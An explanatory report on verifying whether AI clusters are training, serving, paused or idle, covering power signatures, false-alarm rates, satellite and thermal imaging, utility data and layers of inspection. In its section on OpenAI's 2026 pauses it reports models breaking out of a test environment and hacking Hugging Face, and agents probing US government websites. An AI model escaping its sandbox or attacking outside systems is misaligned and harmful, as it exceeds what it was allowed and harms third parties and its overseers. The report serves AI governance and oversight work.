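# Telling an idle, paused or inference-serving AI cluster apart from ongoing training

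## What accelerators do when they train, serve or sit idle

Developers train and run large AI models on clusters, which are halls of accelerators connected by a fast network. Accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips that do the arithmetic. One cluster can do very different work from week to week. In training, it adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. In serving, also called inference, it runs a finished model to answer requests and leaves the weights unchanged. It can also sit idle in more than one sense. Each of these activities loads the chips, their memory and the network differently, so each leaves different traces in heat, electricity, data traffic and records.

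The differences matter when a developer says it has stopped training and somebody else wants to check. The operator is the company or body that runs the cluster and states what it is doing. The verifier is the outside party that checks the statement. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, calls the operator's statement its declaration. The activity named in the declaration is the declared work, which may be serving a model or sitting idle. In that study the verifier owns the sensor and the operator controls the software on the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give such checking the modest aim of increasing one party's confidence that another is keeping to the rules, typically by detecting violations. They have governments in mind, though many of the same methods would suit a regulator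 checking a company.

### One training iteration

A training run repeats a cycle called an iteration. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes how this cycle runs on tens of thousands of GPUs at once.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which each accelerator runs its share of a small batch of training data through the model's layers to get predictions. A formula called the loss function then measures how wrong the predictions are.

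The backward pass works back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This takes longer than the forward pass, for a reason that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, spell out. In a typical layer the forward pass needs one matrix multiplication, Y = XW, where X is the input and W the weights. The backward pass needs two, one for the gradient of the input and one for the gradient of the weights:

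∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ and ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y)

Each accelerator has processed different data, so each has different gradients. The accelerators then exchange gradients through an operation called an all-reduce, which sums or averages them across the cluster and gives every copy of the model the same result. For N copies, the average is g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N.

The last step is the weight update, which in its simplest form is w ← w − ηg, where η is a small step size. Every copy started from the same weights and applies the same g, so the copies stay identical and the next iteration can begin.

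No copy can compute g until all the gradients have arrived. An iteration therefore takes roughly as long as the slowest accelerator needs for its two passes, plus the time for the exchange. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this waiting slows training. They took traces from 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long each job would have lasted if no worker had lagged. Of these jobs, 42.5% ran at least 10% slower than they could have. An uneven split of the model, text sequences of uneven length, and pauses while software freed unused memory were more common causes than faulty machines.

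The chips in that study's jobs exchange intermediate results as well as gradients. When a model is too large for one chip, engineers either assign consecutive layers to different groups of chips, which pass results from one group to the next, or split each layer among several chips, which must merge their partial results after every layer. Data therefore moves between chips throughout the iteration. One slow chip can delay its group, the other groups that depend on its results, and then the gradient exchange for the whole job.

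Power draw follows the same cycle. During the two passes, the arithmetic units run at or near full use, and a GPU draws close to its rated maximum. During the exchange, those units are mostly idle, and the draw can fall close to that of an idle chip. Because the draw of all the chips rises and falls together, adding more chips does not average out the swing, and in large jobs it is big enough to cause problems for electricity utilities. Choukse and colleagues report that the iteration cadence, which is how often the cycle repeats, ranges from about once a second to once in tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

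Training does not have to run in lockstep. Engineers already overlap part of the exchange with computation to reduce waiting, although Choukse and colleagues report that most jobs of this kind keep a significant synchronisation step at the end of each iteration. Asynchronous methods remove the wait, but they are known to reduce accuracy and converge less well. A check that looks for lockstep therefore relies on developers training in the usual way, which is likely as long as the alternatives remain worse.

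The job also saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every so often so that training can restart from that point. The checkpoint contains the model's weights and often the optimiser's state (the running figures that the update rule keeps for each weight). Computation largely stops while the job saves it. Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes power dropping steeply at these moments and recovering tens of seconds later.

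### Serving: prefill and decode

A model that answers requests needs only forward passes. It computes no gradients and updates no weights, so its copies have no updates to synchronize. Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training, because the model generates text and then trains on it. For a language model, inference has two phases with quite different resource needs.

During prefill, the accelerator processes all the prompt's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in parallel. It does this by multiplying large matrices, much as in the forward pass of training. Prefill speed is limited by how fast the accelerator can do arithmetic. Power spikes at the start of a request, but Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) found in *POLCA* that the spike generally lasts less than a second. Prefill also produces the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have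 to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, the chip must fetch the model's weights and the growing cache from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each number it fetches. With a single request under way, it uses each fetched weight for one multiplication and one addition. Memory speed therefore limits decode, and the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. The chip draws less power than in prefill, but for longer.

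Serving software reduces some of this waste by handling many requests in one batch, so that the weights are fetched once for the whole batch. Larger batches take more memory. *PipeMax* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-32B, an open model of 32 billion weights, for which a batch of 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each needs about 133 GB of cache in addition to the weights. Full memory is weak evidence of either serving or training, because training fills memory too. According to Patel and colleagues, training normally uses the largest batch that memory and compute allow.

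The batch keeps changing during serving because requests arrive when users send them and end when the answer is complete, and modern serving software admits and releases them at every decode step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, conclude that decode has a step-by-step rhythm but no stable frequency, because each step does a slightly different amount of work. However, they built this into a simulation and did not measure it on a live site. Wang and colleagues found a regular rhythm in serving on a test bench. They kept a fixed number of requests in progress, and because these started together and reached their output length at similar times, the power rose and fell with a period close to the average time per request. Live chat traffic should be much less regular, but an overnight job that processes a million similar documents might be nearly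 as regular as the bench test.

A popular service runs many copies of its model, and one copy may span several accelerators. Patel and colleagues saw the spike from a prompt on all the GPUs working on the same request, but found no correlation between the spikes of separate copies, whose requests arrive at different times. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so the sum over M copies grows only as √M, whereas the sum over M chips swinging in step grows as M. Ten thousand equal sources in step therefore produce a swing one hundred times as large as ten thousand independent ones. Training is visible from a distance only because of this difference.

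Traffic between machines also differs, though less clearly. Prompts and answers are short pieces of text, while gradients are about as numerous as the weights. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference by linking groups of chips with connections that carry enough data for serving text but far too little for exchanging gradients. However, serving can also create heavy traffic. According to *HyPAIC* (2026), data centres with several clusters commonly run prefill and decode on separate machines, which means sending the cache from one to the other.

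### Off, empty or paused

"Idle" covers three conditions that a verifier would want to keep apart.

When a cluster is switched off, its servers draw no power, its chips lose the contents of their working memory, and an unfinished training run remains only as a checkpoint in storage.

An idle cluster may have its servers on but no program loaded on the accelerators. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) call this state deep idle in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*. The chips then draw a steady baseline level of power.

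A job may also be paused, with the program still loaded and the weights in memory so that work can resume almost at once. A chip in this state draws more power than an empty one. Lei and colleagues followed 756 GPUs in an academic cluster for 31 days and looked for stretches of at least five seconds in which a program was loaded but computing and memory activity stayed below 5% and there was almost no communication. On one GPU model, the L40S, power was about 110 watts during these stretches and fell to roughly 35 watts only after the program ended. All six types of GPU in the study showed a similar gap. Clock speeds often stay high while a program is loaded, and Lei and colleagues suspect that chip designers put quick response ahead of saving electricity.

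That gap is useful to a verifier, with some reservations. The longest pause in Lei and colleagues' controlled test lasted 2,048 seconds, about 34 minutes, so applying the result to a job paused for a week is an extrapolation. They also took the measurements at default settings, and an operator can lower the clock speeds in software, as they did in a prototype.

A served model with no requests to process is in the same state as a paused training job, with a program in memory and low power draw. GPUs for online serving in the academic cluster spent 61% of their loaded time in this state. A verifier cannot distinguish the two cases from that state alone. An empty cluster is good evidence that nothing is training now, but hardly any evidence that the operator has given up the run, because the operator can save a checkpoint, unload the job and load it again a month later.

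### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Whatever a verifier measures, it ends up with a test that either flags an observation as training or lets it pass. Two figures describe how well the test works:

- detection rate = training observations that the test flags ÷ all training observations
- false-alarm rate = innocent observations that the test flags ÷ all innocent observations

A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more training. Kimpson and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate first. They choose the threshold that only 1% of their simulated non-training recordings exceed, then measure how much training the test still detects.

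The recordings last five minutes, so a day holds 288 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a verifier who watched an honest operator around the clock and treated every flag as an alarm would raise about three false alarms a day. The rarer training is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose that 10 observations in 1,000 contain training, and that a test has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag nine or ten of the observations that contain training and about ten of those that don't, so roughly half its alarms will be false. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of non-training work also doesn't carry over to another. A test that rarely flags chat traffic may constantly flag some other non-training workload that has a regular rhythm.

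The table gives the pattern to expect in each state, on a cluster whose operator makes no effort to disguise it.

| State | Power | Memory use | Traffic between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | High, with regular drops that all the chips share | Nearly full: weights, gradients, optimiser state, intermediate results | Heavy, and repeated in every iteration |
| Prefill | High in short bursts, at different moments in different copies | Weights, plus the cache as it builds up | Light between copies; heavier where the cache moves to separate decode machines |
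| Decode | Moderate and uneven, usually without a stable rhythm | Weights plus a growing cache; often nearly full | Light between copies; heavier where the cache arrives from separate prefill machines or one copy spans several machines |
| Paused | Low and flat, but above the level of an empty chip | Still holds the weights and the state of the job | Almost none |
| Empty | Low and flat, at the baseline | Almost nothing | Almost none |
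| Off | None at the servers | Nothing | None |

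## Fixing the claim before inspecting it

An operator that says it has "paused" could mean several things, and evidence that contradicts one meaning can be consistent with another. The operator and the verifier therefore need to agree on the exact claim before anyone collects evidence. Four claims are common.

If the operator claims that the site is off, its servers should draw no power. Lighting, security and standby cooling still use a little, so the verifier needs to know how much. A steady draw clearly above that amount refutes the claim.

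The operator may instead claim that the site is idle. Servers can be on at an idle site, so a power reading refutes the claim only if it exceeds what chips draw when they do no work. Idle chips draw more when a program is still loaded. The operator should therefore state in advance whether the accelerators are empty or hold a paused job. Otherwise, it could later explain away a high reading by saying that a job was loaded.

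If the claim is that the site only serves inference, high power draw is no longer suspicious. A change to a model's weights would refute the claim, so the verifier has to look for signs of one, such as a rhythm that all the chips share, an exchange of gradients or a new checkpoint. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because part of each cycle looks like serving.

The narrowest claim is that one named run has stopped while other training continues. Neither heat nor rhythm can refute it, since the permitted training produces both. The verifier would need evidence that this particular run had continued, such as a checkpoint dated after the pause began or a new job that started from the run's last checkpoint under another name. To help detect a renamed run, the operator could give the verifier a cryptographic hash of that last checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from the file. An inspector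 could then compare it with the hash of the file that a suspicious job loaded. However, changing a single number in the file would change its hash, so this check would help only against a careless operator.

An operator can also empty one hall and continue the run in a rented one. Its claim that the first hall is idle would then be true, but it would have broken its commitment to stop the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules, similarly divides the verifier's task in two. The verifier must establish that the declared uses of computing power are what the operator reports, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Inspecting one site, however thoroughly, covers only part of this task.

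### What OpenAI stopped in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model, were on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

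During the two-week pause, OpenAI was running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards, and some Astra training already met the new requirements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said that other research and work on customer-facing products had also continued. OpenAI's claim to have paused training covered only particular runs, so a meter that detected training at an OpenAI site during those two weeks would not have contradicted it.

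The phrase "intended for deployment" narrows the claim further. In its technical account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning runs, begun in May and June, for several research models "not intended for public release", one of which drove the attack. The two-week pause, as OpenAI worded it, doesn't cover such models.

OpenAI reported a separate measure that probably affected research runs. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. This would have stalled any reinforcement learning run that depended on such tools. But OpenAI restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then readmitted jobs one at a time. Outsiders couldn't tell from this which research runs were active on a given day. The post also doesn't say when the two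 weeks began or ended.

The public's evidence for all this came from OpenAI, through the post and a briefing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the briefing, where the company's chief scientist spoke to reporters. OpenAI had also told Axios earlier in August that it was pausing some work.

The September pause was broader, and its dates are harder to establish. According to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, OpenAI decided to halt training of its latest models hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Outsiders can't check whether this condition has been met, because it depends on OpenAI's own confidence.

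Training resumed within a week of that announcement. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, five days before the disclosure that supposedly preceded it. Perhaps OpenAI stopped training in stages. The notice mentions only *internal* inference, which suggests that service to customers never stopped. It doesn't mention pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so it's unclear from the notice alone whether that had stopped too.

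OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. So for 22 days, anyone relying on the September announcement would have believed that training was still on hold. In the meantime, OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and cut off internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says it now trains frontier models with no live internet access and lists pausing internal training among the ways it paces development, so more claims of this sort are likely.

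The September claim needed more detail to be checkable. OpenAI could have listed the models concerned and every cluster, owned or rented, on which their weights might change. It could also have said whether pre-training counted, given the hour the last job stopped, and promised to announce any restart in advance.

### Outsiders in the building

No outside body appears to have checked either pause. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Their visit may well have overlapped with the first pause, but they had come to examine the software that monitors OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour.

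The access OpenAI gave two external evaluators shows what a check on a pause might be like. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose those removals on their own. If a verifier confirmed a pause on the same terms, readers could not tell whether the company had removed a qualification from the summary.

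The promises became larger in September, when Anthropic, a rival developer, pledged to take in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September. On 16 November, after both pauses had ended, OpenAI announced a smaller arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations and describes a secure on-site environment and procedures for settling disputes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge.

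None of the four has the task of finding out whether training has stopped:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it says they will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
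- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

Some assessors will still see evidence that bears on a pause. ITPro quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them. An assessor who found a checkpoint dated after the declared stop would refute the claim. METR seems best placed, since people who follow the largest run from inside would probably notice whether it was advancing. While they were there, they could support a claim that this one run had stopped.

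Confirming that *all* frontier training had stopped is much harder. It would take a complete list of clusters and of the jobs on them, and OpenAI's published description of the access includes neither. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's terms limit its access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, but Apollo would have trouble checking the reason if it never saw the data. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes.

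Staff could fill some of these gaps if the assessors could talk to them freely. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four seem to have permission to speak to employees and that nobody can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for such evaluations exist yet. The restriction may be tolerable in a study of model behaviour, but it seriously weakens a check on a pause, because the employee who knows of an undeclared training run is the one least likely to be on an approved list.

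Employee-level access would have helped, though even an employee may not know what runs on every cluster. A legal right to that information would probably help more. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that voluntary auditors are "a little bit at the mercy of the company". She favours legal protection for them and wants the government to at least certify them.

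### Six layers of verification and five observers

Embedded assessors are only one possible source of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six, which they call layers. Once fully built, each should be able to verify compliance largely on its own, so that the others still work if one fails. They drew on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and assumed an opponent that has the resources of a state and is determined to hide a violation.

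One layer is security features inside the AI chips, which could log traces of each chip's work for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the verifier has to trust the chip and its supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing.

Two further layers use devices outside the chip, which engineers could fit to existing hardware. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange so that the verifier can check it against the declared work. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power. The verifier reruns samples of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether they give the reported results, then checks whether all the declared work accounts for the amount of computing that the sensor readings imply. Any computing left unexplained could be hidden training.

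The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies, all of which depend on people. The first two have precedents and need little new technology, but their value is uncertain because a violation may involve only a few loyal people who lie well. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent, but third parties struggle to check their reports. Baker and colleagues class satellite images, along with open-source information, as less robust supplements to the six layers.

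Baker and colleagues also judge that determined operators will probably be able to get round the chip, tap and sensor layers until research has made substantial progress, but that the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. If somebody had wanted to check OpenAI's September pause, questioning staff would have been the most practical of the six layers. The pause lasted 11 days, which was too short to design, vet and install tamper-proof sensors. Baker and colleagues are in any case considering longer activities that involve thousands of chips over several months. A verifier that wants to use instruments during a short pause must install them before the operator announces it.

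The layers describe kinds of evidence, and which kinds an observer holds depends on their position. The table shows roughly what five observers could do with their usual access. A cloud host is a company that owns the building and machines and rents them to the operator.

| Observer | What they can see | Nearest of the six layers | Claims they could help to refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Satellite and heat images, public statements | None, unless the outsider is an intelligence agency | Off; sometimes idle |
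| Utility | Electricity delivered to the whole site | Analog sensors, in a coarse form | Off and idle; possibly serving only, if the meter is fast enough |
| Cloud host | Power by row or machine, traffic volumes, which machines the operator has rented | Analog sensors and network taps | Off, idle and serving only, at that host's sites |
| Inspector | Whatever the agreement opens: sensors, taps, chip logs, records, staff | Chip features, taps, sensors and interviews | All four, within the agreed scope |
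| Staff member | Job names, checkpoints, what colleagues are working on | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | All four, for projects they know |

Each of these observers has a different limitation. A utility doesn't see electricity that the operator generates on site. A cloud host doesn't know what its tenant rents elsewhere, and it may be reluctant to inform on a large customer. Staff can usually identify the run, which can't be done from power meter readings, but the verifier must find other evidence to support what they say.

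Access also creates security risks for the operator. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could expose models, data and code to theft, and AI companies have raised a similar concern that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Even an honest operator therefore has a plausible reason to refuse the access that would settle a named-run claim, but much less reason to refuse a power meter.

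### How fast a check must be, and how often it may be wrong

Suppose that an operator breaks its word on the first day of a pause. The time available to catch it depends on the size of the cluster. Take 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and take 10²⁶ operations as the size of a very large training run. Then:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

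An inspector who came once a month could miss the whole run. If the inspector came weekly, the operator could complete nearly a quarter of it between visits. On this imaginary cluster, the 22 days between OpenAI's restart and its announcement would have been enough to complete about three quarters of the run.

Smaller jobs leave the verifier less time. A claim about one named run might concern a job of 10²⁵ operations, which would finish in under three days. Hiding training among permitted activity slows it down and gives the verifier more time. If the sensor readings match the declared work to within 5%, an operator training inside that margin needs more than a year and a half to reach 10²⁶ operations. At 20%, it needs less than five months. The verifier can therefore wait longer when the readings and the declared work match more closely.

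If a verifier acted on every suspicious reading, a false-alarm rate of 1% across the 288 five-minute windows in a day would lead it to make an average of 2.88 false accusations a day against an honest operator, or about 32 during an 11-day pause. If the errors were independent, only about one day in eighteen would pass without a false alarm. Ten honest sites would produce nearly 30 false alarms a day.

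Lowering the false-alarm rate for each window is one remedy, but limiting a single site to one false alarm a month would require a rate of one in 8,640 windows, or about 0.012%. A threshold that strict could miss a lot of real training. Combining many windows into one verdict is more practical, since a training run that lasts all day should trigger far more than three of them. This delays the verdict by hours, or perhaps a day, which is acceptable for a 29-day run. However, errors may come in clusters. If an honest operator's overnight job resembles training, it could set off the test for hours, and counting windows would make the verifier more confident in a mistake.

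An alarm should therefore start an inquiry, in which the verifier asks the operator to explain the reading and open the relevant records. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define an operator's refusal as a breach in itself. They point to nuclear non-proliferation, where a refusal to cooperate can create a presumption that the party has broken the rules.

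## Checking whether a site is idle from its heat and total power

Nearly all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat, which the building has to remove to keep the chips from overheating. Someone outside the site can therefore learn a little about the activity inside by counting the cooling equipment, measuring its temperature, or finding out how much electricity the site receives. A verifier with a trusted meter on the power supply can also calculate how much computing the operator could still be hiding.

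### Counting fans from orbit

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research organisation estimates the size of AI data centres from ordinary satellite photographs. Most modern AI halls need so much cooling that the equipment sits outdoors, around the building or on its roof. In images with pixels of 30 cm or less, analysts can count the cooling units and the fans on each one. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity. From that the analysts estimate the power of the computing equipment, or IT power:

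IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can spoil the result. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistically high for a building of that size.

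These estimates give the cooling system's capacity, but checking a claim that a site is idle requires knowing how much power it is using. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can count cooling towers in a photograph but can't tell how fast the fans are turning. A data centre's exterior changes little after construction, and parked cars show only that staff are probably there. Optical images are therefore better for tracking construction than operations.

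In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed four buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, as structurally complete but "not yet confirmed operational". The substation also looked complete. Analysts who can't tell from a photograph whether a new hall has started running are also unlikely to notice when a running hall stops.

Photographs can at least set an upper limit on a site's computing load, because a hall with too little cooling can't run a large job for long. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* describes how Epoch AI's researchers used this argument against the AI company xAI, which had announced a 1 GW data centre when the image showed only about 350 MW of cooling. This method doesn't work where the cooling isn't visible. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, and water-cooled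 chillers are usually indoors.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent, but their pixels are ten metres wide, larger than the fans in Omaha. To count equipment, an outsider has to buy an existing commercial image or order a new one, and each costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Cloud can make both free and commercial images unusable.

### Measuring heat from above

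Thermal infrared cameras record how warm a surface is, so in principle they can show whether a cooling unit is running. Free satellites don't offer the combination of detail and timing this requires. According to *A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (2026), surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS sensors have pixels about a kilometre wide, while Landsat's thermal data come at 30 metres. Landsat's thermal sensor actually resolves only about 100 metres, and processing produces the finer grid. The Abilene campus covers roughly 900 acres (3.6 square kilometres), so its eight buildings would share about four MODIS pixels.

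*Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual interval between images as about a day for MODIS and 16 days for Landsat 9. An 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September could begin and end between two passes of Landsat 9. Adding images from its twin, Landsat 8, roughly halves the gap. Researchers have nonetheless used Landsat 8's thermal sensor to study the heat load of data centres, in a poster from HAQAST (2025), a NASA air-quality science team.

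Commercial thermal images are much sharper than those from public satellites. SatVu, a London company, launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026, and it had entered commercial service by June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Its pixels are as small as 3.5 metres. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive says the company can see a vehicle, whereas the public satellites can see a building. Customers can have HotSat-2 follow one facility over time. SatVu plans eight satellites, which would shorten the wait between images.

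SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises continuous monitoring that works "regardless of weather". This is hard to accept because the company has one satellite in low orbit, which spends little time over any given site, and cloud blocks thermal infrared. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) presented a showcase image as showing near-real-time activity in a data centre at Rockdale, Texas, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from HotSat-1, whose camera had failed. HotSat-1 operated for six months in 2023, so the image was about two years old. The site is a bitcoin mine with a demand of about 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The image shows that a thermal satellite can pick out active substations and cooling plant at a very large site, but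 detecting AI work at a smaller one would be harder.

The closest example of a pause in SatVu's archive is the 2023 shutdown of Kuwait's Al Zour refinery after a fire. Images from the HotSat-1 satellite showed less activity the next day, but the flare stack was still active two weeks later. A stopped industrial site can stay warm in places, so a verifier needs images from before and after the stop.

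The best example of a documented thermal check of an AI site is a drone survey of the first two buildings at Abilene, each rated at 120 MW. SynMax, a company that sells energy data, reports the survey in its *Vulcan Weekly Research*. Coolant flows over the chips and carries their heat to exchangers outside. SynMax treats warm exchangers as a sign of active computing and cold ones as a sign that the building is idle or off. All the exchangers at both buildings were warm.

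SynMax overstates this as "definitive evidence of live AI workloads", since chips running a stress test would have warmed the exchangers in the same way. Other sources had also already reported both buildings as operating, so the survey doesn't show how often the method would mistake an idle building for a busy one. A single flight couldn't settle when the computing began, though repeated flights might have. Crusoe, which runs the site, puts the start at 30 September 2025, while an industry database lists 31 July. Epoch AI also uses drone video and thermal images to judge when a site is operating.

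In one case, thermal images contradicted a claim that equipment at an AI data centre was idle, although the equipment was generators rather than computers. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, for which the company had sought permission to run 15. The photographs could not rule out that the rest were in storage. HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution* reports that thermal images taken from the air then showed 33 turbines running, and that the Southern Environmental Law Center said the images disproved claims that xAI was only storing more than half of the turbines.

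### What the utility knows

A utility meters the electricity it delivers, but the public usually has only less direct figures. In July 2024, Memphis's utility published the capacities of two substations near Colossus. In May 2025, it said that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW coming through an existing substation and 142 MW through a new one, and that the company had requested another 150 MW. Because the 150 MW xAI was receiving is such a round number, it looks like the supply the utility had made available rather than the power xAI was using. If so, the figure would have been the same even if every chip had been idle.

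Actual meter readings would be far more useful. Utilities commonly record a large customer's consumption about every 15 minutes, which is frequent enough to identify the hour when a 100 MW load disappeared, but they normally treat the readings as confidential. Public grid data cover whole regions, where a change in the weather can easily hide a drop in one site's consumption. On-site gas turbines can also make a busy site look idle, because the utility's meter doesn't measure their output.

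### Why a busy site need not be training

Heat and utility readings can show whether a site is busy, but not whether it is training or serving. The coolant mixes heat from thousands of chips and takes time to carry it outside, which smooths out the once-a-second rhythm of training. A 15-minute utility reading averages out the same rhythm. The readings then show only a level of power, and many kinds of work can produce the same level.

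In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a single server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The server drew 7.92 kW while training a language model with 13 billion weights, and less than 1% more, 7.97 kW, during a stress test that multiplied matrices for no purpose. Training an image classifier drew only 4.68 kW with small batches of images and 6.26 kW with large ones. Training therefore has no single characteristic power level, and serving, which mixes prefill and decode, can fall anywhere in the same range.

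### How much an idle machine draws

To test an idle claim properly, the verifier needs a meter that the operator can't alter, mounted outside the computers, and must know what it reads when the computers are truly idle. Latif and colleagues' node drew 1.86 kW when idle, a little under a quarter of its draw when training the language model.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports power readings from a single NVIDIA A100 in several idle states. Before any program had opened the card, it drew as little as 62.9 watts. With a program and its data loaded, as in a paused job, the lowest reading was 73.4 watts. Just after heavy work it reached 96.2 watts, then fell to 76.5 watts over five successive readings.

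| State | Hardware | Measured power |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cut | Any | None |
| Empty | One A100 | From 62.9 W |
| Program and data loaded, no work | One A100 | From 73.4 W |
| Just after heavy work | One A100 | Up to 96.2 W |
| Idle | Node with eight H100s | 1.86 kW |
| Training an image classifier | Node with eight H100s | 4.68 or 6.26 kW |
| Training a language model | Node with eight H100s | 7.92 kW |
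| Stress test of GPUs and main processors | Node with eight H100s | 8.43 kW |

A loaded A100 draws about 10 watts more than an empty one, much less than the 75-watt difference Lei and colleagues found on the L40S. If H100s behaved like the A100, loading all eight in an idle node would add 84 watts. A meter with an error of ±5% could miss that, since its error would be 93 watts either way. A verifier who wants to tell an empty cluster from a paused one might therefore need a meter on each accelerator.

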